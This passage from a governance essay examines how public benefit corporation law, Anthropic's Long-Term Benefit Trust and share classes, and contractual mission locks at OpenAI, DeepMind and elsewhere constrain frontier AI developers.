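That criticism leaves out a condition that Delaware's attorney general imposed. According to Delaware News (2025), the company must carry out its mission using the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement that is separate from its legal charter. One of those principles is long-term safety, which includes a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first and start helping it. Another is technical leadership, because OpenAI thought it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence how AI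 affects society. If someone cited the long-term safety principle to argue that OpenAI should slow down, the company could cite technical leadership in response.

### Leaving the form

When the Delaware General Assembly created the form, it made changing status difficult. A conventional company needed 90% of its shares in favour to become a PBC, until the state cut the threshold to two thirds in 2015. A PBC needed two thirds to become conventional again. Shareholders who objected when their company became a PBC could also demand appraisal, in which the company buys them out at a fair value set by a court.

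In 2020 Delaware dropped the special voting requirements and the appraisal right for changes in public benefit corporation (PBC) status, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains. The board now proposes the change and a simple majority of the voting shares normally approves it. Shareholders who want a company to remain a PBC now need 50% of the votes to block a change, up from 34%.

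The easier exit may have helped the form spread, since investors will more readily accept a duty they can later remove. For a safety funder, it makes PBC status a weak mission lock unless someone else's consent is also required. OpenAI, for example, can't change its stated mission without the Foundation's approval. An ordinary company that buys all of a PBC's shares can usually end the status with its own votes.

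xAI left the form within about a year of its founding. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, drawing on a CNBC report, says that xAI gave up its status in May 2024, according to records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. CNBC did not report the change until the following year. Nevada had required xAI to publish a yearly report on its effect on society, and this duty ended with the status.

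Musk's critics can reasonably call xAI hypocritical for dropping its public benefit status. The decision is weaker evidence about the effects of that status, because xAI's models might have been no safer if the company had kept it.

Delaware still doesn't allow a nonprofit without shareholders to merge with a PBC, so OpenAI couldn't have used a merger to absorb its charity into the new company. But a charity can sell its assets to a PBC, as Ought did when it created Elicit.

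### The first court ruling

For 13 years, hardly any cases showed how judges would apply the balancing duty. CNA reports that Etsy, the online marketplace, cited this uncertainty as one reason it did not become a PBC in 2017. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came in July 2026 from Nathan Cook, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes.

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students who want to study in the United States, rather than an AI company (Cook, 2026). In January 2025, MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of the month, and it had failed to raise money from new investors. Two of its lenders offered $20 million, but they also wanted the right to convert about $109 million of existing debt into shares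 at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25. MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. The conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%.

Three independent directors considered the offer with their own lawyers and financial adviser, who looked for alternatives. Shareholders with more than half of the stock asked for a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyer had also recommended one, but the directors approved the deal without one.

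Holders of nearly 30% of the shares then sued the three directors for breaching their duties and accused the lenders of helping them. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case under which directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders.

Cook ruled that directors selling a PBC have no duty to pursue price alone, because they must balance it against the other two interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary business decisions. He did not need to decide this because the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome the protection in section 365. They conceded that the directors were independent and had not been grossly negligent. They complained that the search for a better deal had been too narrow, but that complaint concerns only the shareholders' financial interests. They also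 argued that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, but they raised this too late and without supporting facts.

The ruling gives an AI developer's board freedom to choose between buyers. If one buyer offers $100 a share and plans to close the safety team, and another offers $90 and promises to keep it, a PBC's board can accept $90. It could also accept $100, and the ruling would help protect it from shareholders who wanted the safer buyer.

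The ruling also protects whoever takes control. Cook dismissed the claim against the lenders because they could not have assisted a breach if section 365 treats the directors as having met their duties. The agreement gave the two lenders seven board seats and a veto over changes to MPower's corporate documents. Nobody in the case claimed that MPower had neglected international students, but two investment funds took control of a company with a social mission, and a large group of its shareholders could not stop them in court.

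Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. Cook dismissed the case before either side had gathered evidence, the shareholders had conceded a lot, and a higher court could take a different view. A better-prepared shareholder could first request the board's records under section 220 of Delaware's company law. If minutes showed that directors had approved a dangerous model without discussing the danger, a claim that they hadn't informed themselves would be much stronger. Even so, no reported Delaware decision has yet made a PBC's board give more weight to the company's public purpose.

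### A label or a shield

Critics who call the form just a label have a good case on enforcement, because the company writes its own purpose, measures its own progress, and can usually abandon the form by majority vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's listing documents as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thinks the documents play down how much the company would give up for safety.

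Research on how PBCs behave could help settle this, but it would be hard to do well. Companies choose the form, so if PBCs turned out to be more careful, the reason might be that careful founders prefer it. Comparing companies before and after a change of status would help, but many, including Anthropic, have been PBCs since they were founded. The statements to shareholders are of little use as data because each board chooses its own measures. The two dozen listed PBCs, which include an insurer and a maker of glasses, offer little guidance about a frontier AI developer.

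Defenders of the form reply that it is meant to protect directors from shareholders, and that the MPower ruling shows it can do so. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues argue that a board that is informed, disinterested and acting with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners at a law firm that advises companies on adopting the form, so they have an interest in its success, but the ruling supports them on this point.

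This protection matters more after a listing. Anthropic's early investors knew its founders and had chosen a company with an unusual mission. Public shareholders may never have read the charter, and American law firms look for cases when a share price drops sharply. According to CNA, Anthropic warns in its listing documents that its board may not resolve conflicts between the three interests it must balance in shareholders' favour. A shareholder who bought after that warning would struggle to claim that a costly delay was a surprise.

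Anthropic is unlikely to be taken over in the usual sense at its current size, but it could lose its independence by running short of cash, as MPower did. According to thezvi's reading of the listing documents, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If its revenue fell badly, a supplier or investor might offer to rescue it in exchange for control and faster product releases. Anthropic's directors could refuse and look for a less demanding rescuer, even at a worse price for shareholders. They could also accept, and section 365 would probably protect them if they had taken independent advice and considered all three interests.

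## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. The trust took its present form in 2023. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

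### A shareholder with no money at stake

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that customers and employees can bargain with a company over prices and pay, but the general public can't bargain over the risk that an AI model will harm them. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic expected those of AI to be unusually large. It expected the trust to deal with extreme risks rather than intervene in everyday business, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to protect a model from government hackers and not only to release it first.

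*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust for Anthropic, describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a donor's children, who can complain if the trustees misuse their powers, but a purpose trust exists to serve a goal. Anthropic's trust has the same goal as the company, so the trustees must strike the same balance as the company's directors and can't ignore profits, even on a safety question.

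An early version of the plan, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was part of the investment documents for Anthropic's Series A in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Some of the company's first safety-minded investors therefore invested on terms that promised an independent check. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it.

After its Series C round in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock let the trust elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and then three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Investors from that round onwards got one director of their own. Anthropic said it started gradually because it wanted room to correct mistakes in an untested design and thought a young company works best with fewer people to consult.

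Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major decisions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The charter in force in 2024 gave the trust five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. Notice doesn't give the trust a veto, but if the trust elects most of the board and has replacements ready, it could swap directors within five days and have the new ones reject the deal. When it elected one director in five, it could only object.

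Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the burden of a request would clearly outweigh its value. These exceptions are sensible, but the trustees still have to know what to ask for.

### An agreement that outsiders couldn't read

The 2023 documents allow important changes to the trust's powers in three ways. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of the shareholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this third route a failsafe and says the required majority rises as the trust gains power.

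Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the failsafe might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic hadn't said how large the majority had to be or who held the shares that counted toward it. If a few large investors together held enough votes, they could remove the trust's powers the first time the trustees opposed them. Trustees who knew this might never try to use the trust's powers.

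He then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. Changing the trust's rights in the charter required approval from at least 75% of the board and a shareholder vote large enough to meet what the charter called the Transfer Approval Threshold. The board requirement is strong protection once the trust has its majority. On a board of five, four directors would have to approve, including at least two of the trust's three. On a board of seven, six would have to approve, including at least three of the trust's four.

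Stein-Perlman was somewhat reassured to find nothing alarming, but he kept his main objection because the charter protects only the stock. A separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, governs the trustees who hold that stock. Shareholders could take over the trust without amending the charter if the agreement let them replace all five trustees.

He also worried about who could enforce the trust. The agreement allows the company to do so, and also groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but not members of the public. An outside adviser told him that Delaware trusts often have such a clause, and that it matters only if the trustees break the rules. Even if this is right, the people who can take the trustees to court are the ones whose power the trustees are supposed to limit.

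Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the trust is an experiment and that few people get a design like this right on the first try. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects shareholders from trustees who misuse their position. These are good reasons to have a failsafe, but they don't justify keeping its threshold secret. Anyone who invests in or joins Anthropic because of the trust needs to know how many votes it would take to abolish the trust.

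The same gap remained two years later. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) read Anthropic's charter, as amended that September, and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed. That agreement was also private, and it might limit the trust's choice of directors.

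### Appointments that came late

The charter gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board starting on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic's fundraising gave the trust this right about two and a half years before the 2027 date, but the trust did not use it until much later.

| Trust's right | When it began | When the trust used it |
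|---|---|---|
| One director of five | 2023 | May 2024, electing Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent |
| Two directors of five | July 2024 | May 2025, electing Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| A majority | November 2024 | April 2026, electing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement didn't say who had chosen him, but loops infers that the trust did, because other shareholders had already filled all their seats. By then the board was growing from five seats to seven, so the trust needed four directors for a majority instead of three. Anthropic announced on 14 April that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, its fourth director, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular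 AI, 2026).

By then the trust had gone about 17 months without using its right to appoint a majority of the board. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since people who can supervise an AI developer are often busy, and many have investments or jobs that conflict with the role. But it meant that throughout 2025, while Anthropic was growing very fast, the trust had chosen only a minority of the directors.

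The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: Dario and Daniela Amodei by holders of common stock, and Yasmin Razavi by holders of preferred stock. Under the September charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tied vote unless he has a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote management without the vote of one of the other three.

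The vacancy would matter most if the trust wanted to replace the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust can't dismiss Amodei itself, so it has to elect directors who are willing to do so. Its four directors would have enough votes if all seven seats were filled. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote would be three to three, and the motion would fail even if Amodei could not break the tie, because it needs a majority. The trust can fix this by electing one more director, so the weakness comes from how it has used its powers and not from the legal design.

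### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as the directors of many charities do. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others can decline to re-elect a colleague who performs badly. Before they appoint anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

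| First trustees, 2023 | Trustees, late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Neil Buddy Shah, chair |
| Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
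| Kanika Bahl, head of the global health charity Evidence Action | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard astrophysicist |
| Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US | Vacant |

The first five trustees came largely from effective altruism and related parts of philanthropy and AI policy. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust was slow to replace them. Christiano, the only one of the five whose career was in technical safety research, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Shah, the only original trustee still serving, was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to effective altruism.

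The newer trustees are better known for work outside AI. Fontaine advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs uses AI tools in his research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question.

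The blogger thezvi concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the list of trustees supports him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, still describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety, though they cover the other three subjects.

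The directors have a similar mix of skills. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A drug company executive knows how to run an organization that must prove its products are safe before it sells them, which may be more useful to a board than being able to read a machine learning paper. But a director who can't judge the quality of a safety test has to rely on the company's own researchers. The trust had a seat to fill, and electing one director who could judge safety tests would answer most of this criticism.

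Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a question about trustees' independence. The rules bar trustees from having a financial interest in the company, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there still has one. There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would remove the doubt and deter few candidates, since few people become trustees in order to be hired.

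Disagreements between the trust and management would be hard to see from outside, because a trustee can object in private and managers can drop a plan before anyone votes on it. The clearest public sign would be the removal of a director, or the election of one whom management opposed. Stubbs's appointment looked more like agreement, since both Shah and Daniela Amodei praised him in the announcement. Most appointments will probably look similar, whatever the trustees think of the company, because they must consult the chief executive.

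### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day. It filed seven versions in all, the last publicly on 26 October. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the versions, finds that the first gave the founders no special share. Under that draft, the trust would have elected most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would have decided everything else. A later version, which Reuters had seen by late September, added the Class F share.

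| Class | Who holds it | Right to money | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and early investors | Yes | One vote a share, and at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
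| F | A company of seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Popular AI points out that Class T and Class F votes don't add up to a single total. The trust fills four of the seven board seats with its Class T votes and generally can't vote on other shareholder matters. The founders can't use their Class F votes for those four seats, but those votes determine who fills the other three, as well as the outcome of shareholder proposals and most other questions.

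Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, hold non-voting Class N stock. They share in the profits but can't use their stock to elect a director or support a takeover. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote. The same applies to the roughly 5% of the company that Anthropic has put into its Public Benefit Fund.

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred stock elected the third non-trust director. After the listing, the Class F share decides all three elections, so the founders gained a board seat from investors rather than from the trust.

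### Four founders, 50.1% of the vote

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, even if the other three and every public shareholder disagree.

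The number falls as founders leave. If two left, three of the remaining five would be enough, and if only three stayed, two people could direct the majority.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes. The proposal gets 29.94% of the total vote from Class A and 30.06% from Class F, so it passes with 60%. The public therefore decides when the founders have no majority. Seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, so this will happen only if someone abstains, the group shrinks to an even number, or there are more than two options.

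The founders would have considerable influence even then, because they also own Class A shares. The figures in Financial Express add up to about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they all did so, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

This helps explain why founders who plan to give most of their money away would want such a share. If votes came only with Class A stock, every gift to charity would reduce their influence over the company. The share also lets them sell stock without giving up control, whereas a founder who sells shares in an ordinary company loses votes to the buyers.

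### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, but it ends when enough founders leave. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Two accounts of the filing describe this same rule differently. Legal 500 says that the share has no time-based sunset, while thezvi says that it will end eventually.

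At least five founders would have to leave before that happened. The seven have worked together since founding Anthropic in 2021, and several for much longer, so the share could last for decades. Anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within the next few years can treat it as permanent.

After the share ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so shareholders will vote on only about a third of the directors each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to win two elections to get a majority of the board. A buyer of Anthropic would also face the trust, which would still elect most of the directors. thezvi expects the trust to effectively run the company from that point.

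The trust's share has no end date, but the filing provides for the possibility that it ceases to exist. The Standard quotes the reason as a wish to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules. Those rules offer weak protection because they let directors choose caution but seldom require it.

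### Founders and employees against the trust

The founders' 50.1% does not let them outvote the trust over its own seats, but thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This is consistent with loops's finding that the charter contained no override, because loops was reading the September charter, before the structure for the listing added the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock.

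Class E gives employees a vote on a few protected subjects but no money. Employees get votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Early employees usually have the most stock to pledge, so a fairly small group of people who have been at Anthropic for years and know the founders well could hold most of the Class E votes. The class expires when the founders' share does.

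To overrule the trust, four founders would have to agree and then secure enough of the Class E votes. If this means a bare majority, a handful of early employees might be able to supply it, but a threshold of three quarters or more would let a minority of staff who trusted the trustees block the attempt.

Public shareholders, Amazon and Google have no part in this override. The 2023 failsafe instead gave the power to a large majority of shareholders, many of them outside investors. If the new rule replaces the old one, only the company's leaders and employees can now override the trust.

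Whether that is an improvement depends on where the pressure to take risks comes from. Investors who want faster releases would find it harder to remove the trust, while founders who have convinced themselves that they must beat a rival would find it easier. Employees are the hardest to predict. At OpenAI in 2023, staff threatened to resign to get their chief executive back, and Anthropic's staff could help reinstate theirs by voting. But the employees with the most Class E votes have promised the most to charity, and some of them joined because of the company's concern for safety, so they might be the least likely to help remove a trust that was calling for more caution.

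### Protection from investors, or from supervision

The filing says that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, gives the case for this view: the seven left OpenAI in 2020, at times took a different course from other developers on safety, and have stayed together. They also share the vote among themselves, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. An investor who wants the company to cut its safety team can propose it at a shareholder meeting, but the proposal can't pass without the founders' support.

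Shareholders don't always push for more risk, however. According to the same report, activist shareholders raised concerns about policy at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes, resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A safety funder that buys Anthropic shares is in the same position as those activists. It may be able to sue over the balancing duty, but it can't win a vote that the founders oppose.

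The case against founder control is that it strengthens the people the trust is supposed to watch. Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive, Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board, and most of the other five founders have also held senior jobs there. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Even after giving away 80%, each would have about $4 billion, which would still depend on Anthropic's success. In the first draft of the prospectus, no group had as much influence over the company as the trust. In the final structure, the founders hold a majority of the general vote and, together with employees, can overrule the trust.

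I think the override is the more serious problem. The founders' control of the general vote takes power mainly from public shareholders, who were never likely to be a reliable check on dangerous research. That control may even help, because the largest changes normally need both the directors' approval and a shareholder vote. For instance, if a buyer planned to close the safety team, the trust's directors could refuse to recommend the sale, and the founders could vote it down if those directors gave in. But the shareholder vote offers no protection when the founders themselves want to take the risk. Then only the trust's directors could stop them, and an override weakens those directors even if nobody ever uses it.

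Nasdaq rules also weaken the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from some requirements, including the one for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so one of the company's top managers helps decide who should supervise management. The trust still makes the final choice for the seats it elects.

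### The listing and the bills that come with it

The share price was set on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. According to Financer's guide to the listing, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.34 billion. A buyer of all these shares would own a little over 5% of the company and have only a few per cent of the general vote.

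Investors evidently accepted weak voting rights in exchange for a share of the profits, which is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The figures don't show that founder control caused the returns, because companies with strong prospects may find it easier to insist on such control.

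Anthropic told buyers about the founders' Class F share before they paid. This gives the share some legal protection, because those buyers will find it hard to argue that the founders took something from them. Legal 500 contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet security company whose founders ended up in a Delaware court after they tried to add similar control seven years after listing.

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google can constrain its board even though neither company has general votes. Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $111 billion on Google's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Together, these commitments are far larger than Anthropic's cash reserves. If the trust's directors halted a major training run for six months, the company would still owe the money for the computers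 it wasn't using.

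## Mission locks in contracts, share classes and company policies

A mission lock is a legal or contractual device meant to make an organization's purpose hard to change. How hard depends mostly on whether anyone outside the company has to agree to the change. Anthropic's charter attaches the trust's right to elect directors to a share, so the board can't cancel that right by passing a resolution. Many other promises about a company's purpose have much weaker protection.

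| Lock | Who outside the company has to agree to a change |
|---|---|
| Golden share | The shareholder that holds it |
| Ownership by a foundation | The foundation's board, and often a regulator or court if the foundation wants to change its own purpose |
| Contract with an acquirer or business partner | The other party |
| Company policy | Nobody |

The outsider also has to care about the mission. For example, Microsoft's veto over parts of its contract with OpenAI protected Microsoft's profits but did not benefit the public.

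### A share with a veto

A golden share lets its holder block a short list of decisions, however small the holding. The British government kept golden shares in companies it privatized in the 1980s, such as Rolls-Royce, so that it could stop a foreign takeover. Some social businesses have copied the idea. The Purpose Foundation, a charity that promotes it, can veto a sale of the search engine Ecosia because it holds a share of this kind in the company.

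A Delaware company can create a golden share by writing into its charter that nobody may amend the purpose clause without the shareholder's separate consent. The charter has to protect the veto as well as the purpose, or a majority could delete the veto first. The veto should also expressly cover mergers, because Delaware courts have allowed a merger to eliminate a class's special rights where the charter required consent only to amendments.

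Suppose a safety funder holds a golden share in a laboratory whose stated purpose is to make AI safe. The laboratory could license all its tools exclusively to a frontier developer and spend the proceeds on training larger models, without changing its stated purpose. To prevent this, the funder's veto would have to cover exclusive licences and sales of major assets. The veto could also cover training runs above a stated size, but then the funder would be making operating decisions, and other investors might stay away.

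The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares give it both a veto of this kind over the company's mission and the power to appoint directors. A holder with only a veto can't replace managers who neglect the mission. The holder may also go bankrupt, as FTX did, so the charter should pass the veto share to a named charity before creditors can sell it.

### Companies that foundations own

A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can appoint directors as well as block changes. Such foundations are common in northern Europe, where they control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in Denmark and Zeiss in Germany. The founder usually gives the foundation the voting shares, and the company can still sell shares with fewer votes to the public.

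The arrangement is rare in the United States, partly because tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. Since 2018, the law has exempted a foundation that owns all of the voting stock and gives the profits to charity. In 2022, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia instead gave the voting shares to a purpose trust and the non-voting shares to a nonprofit that can engage in politics.

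Steen Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) found that, among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations did about as well as the others between 1982 and 1992. Economists had long expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, since nobody at the foundation gets richer when the company does well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

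*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares 113 foundation-owned Danish companies over the years 2003 to 2008. The companies were more profitable when the foundation kept its distance from management, measured partly by how much the foundation's board overlapped with the company's. This suggests that separation need not reduce a company's profits, but because the study measured profit, it doesn't show that overlap harms a mission. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

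These companies are not a random selection. Founders are more likely to give a foundation a company that is already profitable and stable, and companies that later fail or change owners drop out of the comparison. Researchers can compare firms of similar size in the same industry, but they can't control for founders' reasons for giving companies away. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a foundation took over a typical company, and even weaker evidence of what would happen with an AI developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from investors.

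Profit and survival are also the wrong measures for a safety funder. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors because it wanted a faster response to competition in weight-loss drugs. A foundation that owned an AI developer could use the same power to speed up the developer's work. Foundation boards can also sell the companies they control. In 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey, the chocolate company, tried to sell it to benefit the school they ran. They gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order against the sale.

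### DeepMind's terms with Google

DeepMind's shareholders lost their votes when Google bought the company in 2014, but the deal included a promise to set up an ethics board. Three years later, when a newspaper published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Google still had not told the public who sat on the board.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

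Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks about DeepMind's independence in April 2021. According to The Verge Today, Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after all the money it had put in. That money included a debt of £1.1 billion that DeepMind's parent had forgiven, according to DeepMind's accounts for 2019. Google decided that an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives would review DeepMind's work.

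DeepMind's leaders needed Google's consent and had little to offer in return except their willingness to stay. The 2014 contract isn't public, so Google may have complied with its exact terms. But the people with the best claim to enforce it had either taken their money and left or become Google employees. A seller who wants an ethics board like DeepMind's to last should name an independent body to pick its members and give that body the right to sue.

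### Microsoft's rights after AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once allowed Microsoft to sell OpenAI's earlier technology, but ended Microsoft's commercial rights when OpenAI reached AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements and press reports.

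| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems that can generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to research methods until then or through 2030, whichever comes first |
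| February 2026 | Definition and process stay the same |
| April 2026 | Microsoft gets a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, whatever its technical progress |

The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could argue for years about whether a system meets that test. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would free it from Microsoft's claims, while Microsoft benefited from each year the declaration was delayed.

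The $100 billion test was easier to measure, but it had little to do with the public. A system that outperformed people at most jobs would not have counted as AGI if competition kept its likely profits below that sum. The expert panel of 2025 was a better solution, because neither company could decide alone whether AGI had been reached. The panel lasted six months, and there is no public sign that it ever had a claim to verify.

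In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both treat this as the end of the clause. They are probably right about the payments and the product licence, but the announcement doesn't mention research methods, so the October 2025 limit on them could still apply.

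OpenAI had a commercial reason to renegotiate. It had signed a deal with Amazon worth up to $50 billion, and index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights had put that deal at legal risk. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which AGI might have cut short, became certain until 2030 or the cap.

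Only the two companies had to agree to change the clause. It was supposed to keep AGI out of one corporation's hands for everyone's benefit, but the public was not a party to the contract. A change to a commercial licence also does not clearly fall under any of the four kinds of change that require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general.

Even at its strongest, the clause did not limit capabilities work. It gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, since that would have freed it from its largest partner.

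### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

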